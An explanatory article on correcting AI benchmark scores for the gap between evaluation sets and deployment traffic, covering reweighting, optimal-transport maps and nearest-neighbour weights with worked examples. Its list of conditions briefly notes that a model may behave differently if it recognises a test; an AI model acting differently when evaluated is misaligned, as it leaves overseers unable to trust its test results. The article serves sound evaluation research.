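# Optimal transport for matching AI evaluation sets to deployment traffic

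## The gap between test inputs and real use

Developers usually test an AI model before release by running it on a fixed collection of inputs, called the evaluation set, then scoring each output and reporting the average. Staff may write the inputs by hand or have another model generate them. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, inputs may also arise inside a sandbox, a closed copy of a working computer environment. The inputs that users send the model after release are called deployment traffic. This traffic often differs from the evaluation set in subject, length and wording, and the average score on the evaluation set can then be a poor predictor of the average score in use.

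Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Evaluators would use it to move the test items, or change how much each one counts, until they resembled a sample of real traffic. Whether the adjusted score would then predict how the model behaves in use depends on several conditions, some of them not mathematical.

Suppose a broadband company builds an assistant to answer customers' questions. Before release, its staff use a language model to write 1,000 test questions from the company's help pages, 800 about setting up equipment and 200 about bills. The assistant answers 90% of the set-up questions and 60% of the billing questions correctly, for an average of 84%. After release, 70% of customers' questions are about bills. If the assistant does as well on each kind of question as it did in testing, its average in use is 69%. The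 average falls only because the mix of questions is different.

Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, studied a real case much like this one, a chatbot that answers students' administrative questions at the Warsaw University of Technology. They had Google's Gemini Notebook generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and they collected 322 more by asking students what they had recently needed to know. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' questions 6.8. About half of the students' questions (49%) had no single page that answered them, because they depended on live data or personal circumstances or were too vague. For the rest, the chatbot's search component returned the right page among its first five results only 53% to 55% of the time, depending on the configuration, compared with 82% to 90% for the generated questions. A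 rule that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would have matched the best configuration on the students' questions.

The configuration that led on the generated questions also lost its lead. The reversal depends on about three questions out of 165, so it is safer to conclude that its advantage disappeared than that it became the worse choice. The students wrote their questions for a survey, so these may be shorter than live ones. The drop itself is too large for either problem to explain fully. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) reports a gap in the same direction between human-written and generated questions for every method it tested. It suggests that generated questions may be easier because they share more wording with their source documents.

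### Notation and the main assumption

Let *x* stand for one input in full: the user's message together with any earlier conversation, instructions or files that the model receives with it. *P* is the distribution of inputs in the evaluation set and *Q* is the distribution of inputs in deployment traffic. The score *s*(*x*) is the model's expected score on input *x*. It has to be an expected score because a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and a grader can mark the same answer differently. An ordinary benchmark result estimates the average of *s* over *P*:

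Σ *P*(*x*) *s*(*x*), summed over all inputs *x*.

The evaluator who wants to know how the model will do in use needs the average over *Q*:

Σ *Q*(*x*) *s*(*x*).

In the broadband example these are 84% and 69%. The calculation assumed that the mix of inputs changes after release but the function *s*(*x*) does not. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes it as the common assumption behind methods that estimate a deployed model's performance without freshly scored data. The usual remedy is to give more weight to test items that are more typical of the target setting, an approach that *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) traces to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

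In practice nobody can write down the probability of every possible text, so evaluators work with a description of each input. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, set out covariate shift for language-model benchmarks in this form. They describe each item by a profile *z*, such as its subject or difficulty, and write *y* for whether the model answers correctly. In simplified form, their assumption is

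*Q*(*z*, *y*) = *Q*(*z*) × *P*(*y* | *z*).

The estimate combines the mix of profiles in traffic with the chance of a correct answer within each profile, measured on the benchmark. This works only if *s*(*x*) is stable and real questions with a given profile are, on average, as hard as test questions with that profile. The Warsaw data don't meet the second condition when the profile is the question's topic. The search component did worse on students' questions than on test questions in six of the seven largest topics that both sets contained. Weighting each topic by its share of traffic would therefore have left much of the error in place.

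A stable score function is also of little use where the evaluation set has no items. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an extreme case, in which a model could produce harmful output only on a class of inputs that makes up almost none of the test distribution but almost all of the traffic. The model is then likely to produce no harmful output in testing and to produce it for nearly every input in deployment. To rule this out, an evaluator needs overlap, meaning that every kind of input found in traffic also occurs in the evaluation set.

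An evaluator never has *Q* itself, but may have a reference sample, a finite set of real inputs such as last month's logged conversations, to which the evaluation set can be matched. If the evaluator can run the model on the reference sample and score the results, no correction is necessary, but often this is not possible. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) points out that real queries tend to be open-ended and dependent on context, so reference answers are hard to obtain in quantity. Benchmark items usually come with answers, and a correction is appealing because it would combine those answers with the real sample's mix of inputs.

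Matching also requires a way to measure the distance between two texts. The usual approach is to represent each text as an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar texts lie close together. Most of the measurements below rely on embeddings or on labels assigned by a language model, so they miss whatever those methods fail to capture.

### How large the gap is

Kaur measured how much two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, differ from ordinary use. Both are collections of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. Kaur compared them with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public log of conversations with chatbots, using both word counts that give rare words more weight and a neural embedding. Benchmark prompts were more similar to each other than to user queries on both measures. The average similarity was 0.18 among benchmark prompts and 0.057 between benchmark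 prompts and user queries by word counts, and 0.19 and 0.055 by the embedding.

Part of this threefold difference would appear in any comparison between a narrow collection and a broad one, because ordinary users write about so many things that two of their queries picked at random would also have little in common. The comparison between whole distributions is more informative. The two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user queries, so pooling them would not produce something close to traffic. Kaur limits the finding to ordinary use, since LMSYS-Chat-1M is not a sample of deliberate attacks. A benchmark of harmful requests might closely resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to check this against.

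The climate study by Liu and colleagues shows how benchmark questions differ from user queries on the same subject. They took 3,083 questions from ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models generated from textbooks and experts partly checked. They compared these with 6,070 opening queries about climate change from three sources: LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar public log called WildChat, and ClimateQ&A, a climate chatbot used by the French public. A language model labelled every question by topic, user intent and the form of answer needed.

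Atmospheric science's share of the benchmark was about 63 percentage points larger than its share of user queries, while climate policy and the energy transition were almost absent from the benchmark. Fact lookups made up 60% of the benchmark, about 40 points more than their share of user queries. Users more often wanted advice or help with writing. The shares of individual answer formats differed by up to 37 points, as the benchmark used more short values and multiple choice while users wanted paragraphs and lists.

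Topics were closely matched across the three user sources, with similarities of 0.94 to 0.98, so an evaluator trying to correct a test set would have a fairly stable target. When Liu and colleagues compared only questions about atmospheric science, the differences in intent and answer form remained, so an evaluator who corrected the topics alone would still be testing the wrong kind of question. The study covers one family of benchmarks and compares no model scores, so it does not show how much a correction would change a score.

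*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents with 1,229 problem statements from two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from bug reports and feature requests on GitHub. Of the real requests, 88% stated the problem and little else, compared with 7% of the benchmark's problem statements. The real requests were casual in tone 87% of the time, while 94% of the benchmark's statements were formal. The study then used a language model to rewrite 381 benchmark problems in the style of real requests, without changing the underlying task or its correct solution. All seven models tested solved fewer of the rewritten problems, with an average drop of 6.4 percentage points.

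Because the tasks stayed the same, the drop must come from how the requests were written. In further tests, missing information accounted for most of the drop. For bug fixes, stating what the software should do raised the success rate by about 8 points, while a casual or formal tone made only a small difference that varied by model.

Rewording a benchmark's tasks cannot add the categories of work it lacks. *SWE-chat* (2026), which describes the dataset behind the developer sessions that Kim and colleagues used, reports that developers most often wanted to understand existing code. In benchmarks of the SWE-bench type, the task is to produce a finished change to the code. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) sorted the tasks of 43 agent benchmarks by occupation and found them heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics,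 a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the examples. Employment is not a measure of traffic, though, and people may well ask AI agents for programming help far more often than the number of programmers would suggest.

All of these comparisons treat traffic as fixed. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) examines how much it varies, using a framework called LENS. The study took English prompts sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024, as recorded in WildChat, and built 192 pairs of prompt groups that differed in date, type of user (early or late adopters, heavy or light users) or location. It compared the groups using MAUVE, an embedding-based measure on which 1 means that two collections of text are alike and 0 that they have almost nothing in common. Random samples of WildChat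 scored 0.96 against each other. Prompts from different periods averaged 0.54, those from different user groups 0.61 and those from different places 0.05.

They then trained 81 models on prompts and responses from one side of these pairings and tested them on prompts from the other side. GPT-4o judged whether each model answered better than a model trained on prompts from the same source as the test. The models trained on shifted data lost 73% of these comparisons on average. This figure doesn't measure how much worse their answers were. The experiment also studied a shift between training and use, whereas evaluators face a shift between testing and use.

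Models separated from the test prompts by time lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%, while models separated by user group lost 87% and won 2%. Yet by MAUVE, the user groups were slightly more alike than the time periods. The smaller disadvantage over time may be partly because the rival's training data also covered the earlier months, so the two models had much in common. In these comparisons, the measured distance between two sets of prompts did not reliably predict how much performance would suffer. For the same reason, a correction that shrinks the distance between an evaluation set and traffic might do little to make the score more accurate.

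### What a correction would have to achieve

Particle physicists have a similar problem with simulated collisions, which never quite match real ones. In *A continuous calibration of the ATLAS flavour-tagging classifiers via optimal transportation maps* (2025), the ATLAS Collaboration, which runs a detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, corrected its simulation by fitting an optimal-transport map to real collision data. The map shifts the simulated values as little as possible while making them follow the real distribution.

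A similar correction can turn a benchmark score into a useful forecast of a model's average score in deployment only if five conditions hold.

1. The correction reproduces the reference distribution. After it, the evaluation set should look like the reference sample, including in respects that played no part in the fitting. An evaluator can check this without scoring anything. Poor overlap makes it hard to achieve: 7.5% of the Warsaw students' questions concerned the academic calendar, and the generated set had no questions in that category to which anyone could give more weight.

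2. The representation contains everything that affects scores. Two sets of inputs can agree perfectly in an embedding and still differ in difficulty. If an embedding registered the tone of a coding request but missed whether the request described the desired behaviour, a match would correct the feature that hardly matters and leave the one worth 8 points.

3. The reference sample represents future traffic. Logs come from the past, and often only from users who agreed to share them. The LENS results suggest that a sample from one period, or from one group of users, can be a poor stand-in for another.

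4. The model behaves the same on the same input in test and in deployment. This is the stable *s*(*x*) of covariate shift, and it can fail if the model recognises a test or if its tools work differently in the sandbox. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured the two kinds of error separately at OpenAI, when they forecast a new model's misbehaviour by replaying conversations from an older one. Their largest errors came mainly from differences between the test environment and the live product, and much less from changes in what users sent.

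5. The average over traffic is what the evaluator wants to know. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, collected 28 cases in which systems that did well on standard measures proved much less useful in practice, and in some of them a good average concealed failures for particular groups of people. A perfectly corrected score would still be an average, in which a request that arrives once in a million conversations counts for one part in a million, however much harm a bad answer to it could do.

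## Two corrections: changing weights and moving items

An evaluator can make an evaluation set resemble deployment traffic by reweighting, which changes how much each test item counts in the average, or by transport, which changes the items themselves and keeps their weights. *Mind the Gap* (Algren, Golling and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to correct simulated particle collisions, calls these vertical and horizontal calibration. The names make sense on a histogram, where reweighting makes the bars taller or shorter and transport moves their contents sideways.

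Reweighting needs no new scores, but it can reduce the effective sample size to very few items. Transport avoids that loss, but the evaluator then has to know the model's score on each item in its new form.

### Reweighting by the density ratio

The density ratio of an input is its probability in traffic divided by its probability in the evaluation set:

*w*(*x*) = *Q*(*x*) / *P*(*x*).

In the broadband example, billing questions make up 70% of traffic and 20% of the evaluation set, so each billing question gets a weight of 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, and each set-up question gets 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. The 200 billing questions then count as 700 and the 800 set-up questions as 300. The weighted average is (700 × 60% + 300 × 90%) / 1,000 = 69%, which is the average on deployment traffic.

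The same thing happens for any pair of distributions. The average of *w*(*x*) *s*(*x*) over the evaluation set is

Σ *P*(*x*) *w*(*x*) *s*(*x*) = Σ *P*(*x*) [*Q*(*x*) / *P*(*x*)] *s*(*x*) = Σ *Q*(*x*) *s*(*x*).

*P*(*x*) cancels, leaving the traffic average. Covariate shift lets the same *s*(*x*) appear on both sides, and overlap makes the division possible by ensuring that *P*(*x*) is above zero wherever *Q*(*x*) is. Owen's (2018) lecture slides, *Monte Carlo*, give this derivation for importance sampling, the general technique of drawing from one distribution to estimate an average over another.

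If overlap fails, the sum leaves out the missing inputs. Evaluators usually know the density ratio only up to a constant factor, so they divide by the total of the weights, which gives the average score on the part of traffic that the evaluation set covers. In the Warsaw study, the evaluation set doesn't cover questions about the academic calendar, which make up 7.5% of students' questions. The true average could therefore differ from a reweighted score by up to 7.5 percentage points, even if every weight were correct.

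*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) applies the idea to categories of harmful content, weighting a model's failure rate in each category by how common that category is in real user queries. Refusal rates on the benchmark were similar for sexual content and for violence and extremism. After weighting, the estimated rate at which users would encounter sexual content was about ten times the rate for violence and extremism, because users ask for sexual content more often. The estimate would be too high if the benchmark's prompts were more likely to produce harmful answers than real queries in the same category.

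With a handful of categories, an evaluator can find the weights by counting. With a richer description, such as an embedding, evaluators usually train a classifier to distinguish test items from items in the reference sample of traffic. If the training data contain equal numbers of both and the classifier assigns a probability *c* that an item came from traffic, the item's weight is the density ratio *c* / (1 − *c*). A probability of 0.5 gives a weight of 1, and 0.9 gives 9. When *c* is close to 1, a small error in the classifier can multiply an item's weight by about ten, since 0.99 gives 99 and 0.999 gives 999.

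### What reweighting costs

A weighted average is less precise than an ordinary average of the same number of items, because the heavily weighted items dominate it. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision. Suppose that every score has the same variance σ² and that the weights are fixed. The variance of the weighted average is then σ² Σ*wᵢ*² / (Σ*wᵢ*)², while the variance of an ordinary average of *n* items is σ² / *n*. Setting the two equal gives

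effective sample size = (Σ*wᵢ*)² / Σ*wᵢ*².

Algren and colleagues express the loss as a dilution factor ρ, the mean squared weight divided by the squared mean weight. *N* weighted items are worth *N* / ρ equally weighted ones. Because density ratios average exactly 1 over the evaluation set, the factor simplifies to

ρ = Σ *P*(*x*) *w*(*x*)² = Σ *Q*(*x*) *w*(*x*),

which is the average weight of an input drawn from traffic. It equals 1 when the two distributions are identical and is larger otherwise. For the broadband company it is 0.3 × 0.375 + 0.7 × 3.5 = 2.56, so its 1,000 test questions are worth about 390.

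The loss can be much worse. Owen describes a simulation of a project with ten tasks in which a poor choice of sampling distribution reduced 10,000 runs to an effective sample size of 4.9, and one run carried 43% of the total weight.

One remedy is to flatten the weights by raising each to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the broadband weights become 1.87 and 0.61, and the effective sample size rises from 390 to 747. But the weighted score becomes 77%, about halfway between the uncorrected 84% and the true 69%. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* describes this as a trade-off between the extent of the correction and the variance that large weights cause. The best power depends on things the evaluator doesn't know, such as how noisy the scores are and how accurately the classifier estimated the weights.

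The formula for effective sample size is an approximation. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, point out that it uses only the weights, not the quantity being averaged. This matters little in the broadband example. The weighted score is as precise as a score on 358 real questions, rather than 390, because the results on billing questions vary more. In other cases the same weights can work well for one quantity and very badly for another. When Elvira and colleagues estimated the mean of one bell-shaped distribution from samples of another with a different mean, the formula always overestimated the effective sample size, and the error was worse the further apart the means were.

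A high effective sample size also does not mean that an evaluation set is large enough to measure rare failures. If the set already matches traffic, every weight is 1 and the effective sample size is *N*, whatever the evaluator wants to measure. But Owen calculates that estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million event to within about 10% takes some 100 million ordinary samples.

### The Gaussian case

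Normal, or Gaussian, distributions show how quickly the loss grows. Describe each item by one number, and let that number have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the evaluation set, and mean δ and standard deviation 1 in traffic. The density ratio is then

*w*(*x*) = exp(δ*x* − δ²/2),

and its average over traffic is ρ = exp(δ²). With means two standard deviations apart, ρ is *e*⁴, or about 55, and 10,000 test items are worth about 183.

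When a description has several independent dimensions, their dilution factors multiply. A shift of 0.7 standard deviations would be hard to notice on a graph, and in one dimension it gives a factor of only 1.6. The same shift in each of ten dimensions gives *e*⁴·⁹, or about 134.

If the means agree and the variance in traffic is *r* times the variance in the evaluation set, the factor is 1 / √(*r*(2 − *r*)). It stays small until *r* is close to 2, and it is infinite for *r* ≥ 2. In that range, the squared weights far from the centre grow at least as fast as the items become rare, so their average is infinite. One such dimension makes the whole factor infinite.

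| Difference between traffic and evaluation set | Dilution factor | What 10,000 items are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shifted by 1 standard deviation, one dimension | 2.7 | 3,679 |
| Mean shifted by 2 standard deviations, one dimension | 55 | 183 |
| Mean shifted by 0.7 standard deviations, ten dimensions | 134 | 74 |
| Mean shifted by 0.7 standard deviations, 100 dimensions | 2 × 10²¹ | less than one |
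| Variance 1.5 times as large, one dimension | 1.15 | 8,660 |
| Variance 1.9 times as large, one dimension | 2.3 | 4,359 |
| Variance at least twice as large, one dimension | infinite | 0 |

Reweighting can still work when the factor is infinite, although Algren and colleagues conclude that it is impossible. Overlap still holds, and the weighted average still approaches the right answer as the evaluation set grows. However, the average can look stable for a long time and then jump when a rare item with an enormous weight appears. The effective sample size computed from a finite sample is not a reliable warning of this, because it always lies between 1 and *N*.

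Owen also cites a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that measures error by its typical size instead of its variance. By that standard, the number of items needed is roughly *e* raised to the logarithm of the weight, averaged over traffic. The two-standard-deviation shift needs about 7 items and a doubled variance just over 1, so reweighting in one dimension is often more practical than the dilution factor suggests. But 100 dimensions shifted by 0.7 each still need about 44 billion. Embeddings commonly have hundreds of dimensions, and weighting by all of them could easily leave an evaluator with almost no usable data.

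Much of this loss may be unnecessary. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) note that a shift in a feature unrelated to the outcome still changes the weights, and can make the result less precise even when the evaluator knows the density ratio exactly. For instance, tone made little difference in the RealSWE study, so weighting coding requests by tone would reduce the effective sample size but barely change the score.

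Jiao and colleagues first learn a short description of each input that keeps what predicts the outcome, then compute weights from that description alone. Their bounds on prediction error show why fewer dimensions help. For moderately smooth functions, halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data with five dimensions and more than a quadrillion times as much with 100. These are worst-case guarantees for training a predictor, and an evaluator who only needs an average may do better. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) also recommends reducing the number of dimensions before weighting, because it brings the two distributions closer.

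Evaluators have to choose between a long description, which makes the weights erratic, and a short one, which may leave out something that affects scores, such as whatever makes real inputs harder.

### Moving the items

Optimal transport began with a problem about earthworks. In 1781 the French mathematician Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch of the same volume with the least effort. In the modern version, which Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, set out, the pile is the distribution *P* and the ditch is *Q*. A transport map *T* specifies a destination *T*(*x*) for every *x*, such that the moved items follow *Q*. Monge's problem is to find, among all the maps that achieve this, the one with the smallest average cost

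Σ *P*(*x*) *c*(*x*, *T*(*x*)),

where *c*(*x*, *y*) is the transport cost of moving an item from *x* to *y*.

After the move, the average score is Σ *P*(*x*) *s*(*T*(*x*)), which equals the traffic average Σ *Q*(*y*) *s*(*y*). This formula uses each item's score at its destination. An evaluator who moved the items but kept their old scores would get the original benchmark average.

A map cannot always match the evaluation set to traffic, because it sends everything at one point to the same destination. Suppose the broadband company describes each question only by its category. All the set-up questions are then at one point, which has 80% of the probability, and a map must either leave them all there or turn them all into billing questions. Matching traffic requires moving 50% of the total probability to billing and leaving the other 30% where it is.

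In 1942 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich removed this restriction by replacing the map with a transport plan, a table of how much probability goes from each starting point to each destination. Each row must add up to what the evaluation set has, and each column to what traffic has. Suppose it costs nothing to leave a question in its category and 1 to change it. The cheapest plan for the broadband company is then:

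| | To set-up | To billing | Total in evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| From set-up | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| From billing | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Total in traffic** | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

Its total cost is 0.5, which is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions for this choice of cost. Other plans also satisfy the row and column totals. For example, pairing test questions with real ones at random has a total cost of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Random pairing is always possible, so at least one plan always exists. For finite samples, finding the lowest-cost plan is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers can solve exactly. When both samples have the same number of equally weighted items, at least one lowest-cost plan is a one-to-one matching.

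Even where a map exists, there may be no lowest-cost map. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, gives an example in which the starting points lie on a vertical line and the destinations are divided equally between two parallel lines, one unit to the left and one unit to the right. With squared distance as the cost, a plan that splits every point equally between left and right has a cost of 1. A map cannot split a point, but it can send alternate narrow bands of points left and right, and its cost approaches 1 as the bands get narrower. *Stability of the Monge Map in Semi-Dual Optimal Transport* (2026) states more generally that maps can come as close as desired to the cost of the best plan, provided that no single starting point has positive probability.

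### Brenier's theorem and the Gaussian map

The French mathematician Yann Brenier found conditions under which a best map does exist. Let the cost be squared distance, let both distributions have finite variance, and let *P* have a density, so that its probability is spread through the space and not concentrated on points, lines or surfaces. Brenier's theorem then guarantees a single cheapest plan, which sends each *x* to one destination. The resulting map is unique, apart from its values on a set of inputs with probability zero, and it is the gradient of a convex function:

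*T*(*x*) = ∇φ(*x*).

The slope of a convex function of one variable never decreases, so in one dimension the optimal map keeps items in order, sending the median to the median and the 90th percentile to the 90th percentile. *Statistical Convergence Rates of Optimal Transport Map Estimation between General Distributions* (2024) gives the simple example *T*(*x*) = *x* + 1, the derivative of the convex function *x*²/2 + *x*. Higher dimensions have no single order to preserve. The equivalent property there is that no group of items could lower its total squared distance by exchanging destinations.

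The choice of squared distance matters because it favors many short moves over one long one. *Transport away your problems* (Pollard and Windischhofer, 2021), which proposed using optimal transport to correct particle simulations, illustrates this with a row of ten books that has to move one place to the right. This can be done by shifting every book one place or by moving the leftmost book to the far right end. The total distance is the same either way, but the total squared distance is 10 for shifting ten books one place and 100 for moving one book ten places.

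For two normal distributions in one dimension, the optimal map is

*T*(*x*) = real mean + (real standard deviation / simulated standard deviation) × (*x* − simulated mean).

In AI evaluation, "simulated" refers to the evaluation set and "real" to the reference sample. Suppose question lengths are roughly normal in both, with a mean of 16 words and a standard deviation of 4 in the evaluation set, and a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2 in the reference sample. A 20-word evaluation question is one standard deviation above its mean, so the map sends it to one standard deviation above the reference mean, which is 7 + (2/4) × (20 − 16) = 9 words.

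This map works where reweighting does badly. When the means are two standard deviations apart, it adds two standard deviations to every item, and all 10,000 items still count equally. When the variance in traffic is twice as large, it stretches the items away from their mean by a factor of √2. The evaluation set and traffic don't need to overlap, since the map can move items to places where the evaluation set had none.

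These advantages assume that the evaluator knows the map, but in practice the evaluator has to estimate it from finite samples. A finite list of items has no density, so Brenier's theorem applies only to the distributions the samples come from. Pollard and Windischhofer approximate the map with the gradients of neural networks whose design and training push them towards convex functions.

### Many maps give the same distribution

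The moved items can match the reference sample even if individual items went to the wrong places. In the question-length example, an evaluator could reverse the order, sending the 20-word question to 5 words instead of 9 and every other question to the mirror image of its optimal destination. The resulting lengths would match real ones just as well, because a normal distribution is symmetric. The average squared movement would be 117 instead of 85, but the evaluator could not tell from the two distributions which pairing is correct.

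Pollard and Windischhofer give an example in two dimensions. Simulated events fill a square evenly, and real events fill the same square rotated by 45 degrees about its centre. One map rotates every event. Another pulls the corners of the square inwards along the diagonals and pushes the middles of the sides outwards to form the new corners. Both reproduce the real distribution exactly. If the sides are two units long, each corner moves 1.08 units under rotation and 0.41 under the other map.

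Brenier's theorem rules out rotation as the optimal map for squared distance, because the gradient of a function cannot circulate around a point. Yet rotation could be the true explanation, for instance if someone had mounted a detector at the wrong angle. Pollard and Windischhofer say that if physicists already trust the simulated distances from the centre, they should choose a cost that penalises inward and outward movement. In their slides, *Calibrating stochastic simulations with optimal transport*, they add that rotation becomes the optimal map for the same data if the cost uses distances measured as on the surface of a cone.

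Choosing the map that moves items least is therefore a preference, and it needs a reason from outside the mathematics. Pollard and Windischhofer prefer this map because a particle simulation already contains much accurate physics, which a correction should disturb as little as possible. Chewi and colleagues give a different reason, from biology. Measuring a cell's genetic activity destroys the cell, so nobody can observe the same cell twice. Optimal transport is a natural way to pair earlier cells with later ones if, over a short time, cells change much as if they were moving down a slope.

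The argument from accurate simulation is weaker for AI benchmarks because nobody designed them to match traffic closely. Turning the climate benchmark's many questions about atmospheric science into the ones users ask would be a large change, and there is little reason to expect the smallest total change to be the most faithful one.

If the evaluator can run the model on the moved items and grade the outputs, the pairing makes no difference, because any map that reproduces *Q* gives the same average score. The pairing matters when an item keeps something from before the move, such as a reference answer or an old score. In the optimal plan for the broadband company, half of all test questions change from set-up to billing. If the plan pairs a question about connecting a router with one about a late fee, the correct answer to the first is not a correct answer to the second.

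## What optimal-transport weights compute

Weights based on density ratios become erratic when the description of each input is long. Optimal transport can also supply weights if the evaluator changes the problem slightly.

Ordinary transport produces no new weights, because it takes the weights of both samples as given. In the broadband company's plan, the rows had to add up to 0.8 and 0.2, the shares of set-up and billing questions in the evaluation set. The plan shows what to move, but the evaluation set still consists mostly of set-up questions. To obtain weights, the evaluator drops the constraint on the row totals and keeps only the one on the column totals, which describe traffic. Vayer and Lasalle (2025), in *A note on the relations between mixture models, maximum-likelihood and entropic optimal transport*, call the result a semi-relaxed transport plan. For the broadband company,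 the lowest-cost plan of this kind moves nothing, so its cost is zero. Its rows add up to 0.3 and 0.7, the correct mix.

Reygner and Touboul (2020), in *Reweighting samples under covariate shift using a Wasserstein distance criterion*, solved the problem for samples of any kind. Their motivating example is engineers who must simulate one part of a machine before colleagues have simulated the parts that supply its inputs. The engineers run their simulation on made-up inputs. It takes too much computing to repeat, so when realistic inputs arrive they can only reweight the old results. An evaluator with a scored benchmark and a new sample of logs is in much the same position. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, solve the same weighting problem to evaluate language models.

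### The nearest-neighbour theorem

The evaluation set contains items *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, and the reference sample contains inputs *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ, each with probability 1/*m*. A plan assigns a mass *pᵢⱼ* ≥ 0 to each pair of an item *xᵢ* and an input *yⱼ*. The masses for each input must add up to 1/*m*. The masses for each item add up to its weight *wᵢ*, which the evaluator is free to choose. The aim is to minimize the total cost Σ *pᵢⱼ* *c*(*xᵢ*, *yⱼ*).

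Reygner and Touboul's proof takes only a few lines. Write *dⱼ* for the cost between *yⱼ* and the test item nearest to it. Every unit of mass paired with *yⱼ* costs at least *dⱼ*, so the total cost of any plan is at least

Σⱼ (Σᵢ *pᵢⱼ*) *dⱼ* = (1/*m*) Σⱼ *dⱼ*.

A plan that pairs each reference input entirely with its nearest test item costs exactly this much, so no plan can be cheaper. Adding up the masses for each test item gives the weights:

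*wᵢ* = (number of reference inputs whose nearest test item is *xᵢ*) / *m*.

The proof works because the row totals are free, so pairing one reference input with a test item never restricts how the others can be paired. The same weights are optimal for distance, squared distance and any other cost that grows with distance. Computing them only requires finding the nearest test item to each reference input, without solving a linear program.

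The weights add up to 1, so an evaluator must multiply them by *n* to compare them with density ratios. The weighted score is the average, over the reference sample, of the score recorded for the nearest test item. In effect, the evaluator predicts the model's score on each real input by copying its score on the most similar test item.

If several test items are equally near, any division of the mass among them has the same transport cost. The broadband company describes questions only by category, so all 200 billing questions are equally near to every real billing question. Giving one of them the whole 0.7 would make the score depend heavily on a single answer. Splitting the mass equally gives each one 0.7/200. Multiplying that by 1,000 gives 3.5, which is the density ratio.

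### A worked example

Suppose one number describes each input. The evaluation set has items at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the model answers the first two correctly and the last two incorrectly. The reference sample has ten inputs.

| Test item | Score | Reference inputs nearest to it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.9, 6 | 0.2 |

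The score rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the effective sample size falls from 4 to 1 / (0.2² + 0.5² + 0.1² + 0.2²) = 2.9.

The Wasserstein distance to the reference sample falls from 0.60 to 0.47, the mean distance from a reference input to its nearest test item. The input at 6 contributes 0.30 of that 0.47 because its nearest test item is three units away. It still adds as much to item 3's weight as the input at 2.9 does, so you cannot tell from the weights that one input is matched closely and the other poorly.

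The optimal weights also move the mean the wrong way. The reference inputs have a mean of 1.73, while the test items have a mean of 1.5 with equal weights and 1.3 with the optimal ones. Minimising the Wasserstein distance gives the closest match that weights can achieve by that measure, but this may not be close enough to satisfy condition 1, that the corrected set reproduces the reference distribution. Comparing a simple quantity, such as average prompt length, between the weighted test set and the reference inputs can reveal the problem.

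### How the weights relate to density ratios

Each test item's weight is the share of the reference sample that is closer to it than to any other test item. The weight depends on how common similar inputs are in traffic and on how far away the neighbouring test items are, which is partly a matter of chance.

The weights are therefore uneven even when they should all be equal. If inputs lie along a line and the evaluation set already has the same distribution as traffic, some test items still have wider gaps around them than others. This reduces the effective sample size to about two thirds of the number of test items with a very large reference sample, and to about 40% with a reference sample only as large as the evaluation set.

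The evaluator can reduce this noise by dividing each reference input's mass equally among its *k* nearest test items instead of giving it all to one. Lin, Ding and Han (2021), in *Estimation based on nearest neighbor matching*, prove that if overlap holds, the resulting weights, multiplied by *n*, approach the density ratio as both samples grow, provided that *k* also grows, but more slowly than the samples. Under these conditions, transport weights and density ratios approach the same correction.

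An evaluator who wants only the average score may not need accurate weights for individual items. Portier, Truquet and Yamane (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Sampling for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, study the method of copying scores from nearby items and find that, leaving out constants, the error in the average is at most about

(*k*/*n*)^(1/*d*) + 1/√*n* + 1/√*m*,

where *d* is the number of dimensions. A larger *k* increases the first term and reduces neither of the others, so they recommend a single neighbour. Errors in individual weights largely cancel in the average.

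Reygner and Touboul reach a different conclusion for traffic in which the same input recurs. If 5% of users send an identical greeting, the nearest test item receives at least 5% of the weight, however large the evaluation set is. If the model's answers vary and the evaluator ran that item only once, whether that run passed or failed changes the score by at least 5 percentage points. The two results are compatible because Portier and colleagues assume that inputs have a density, which rules out exact repeats.

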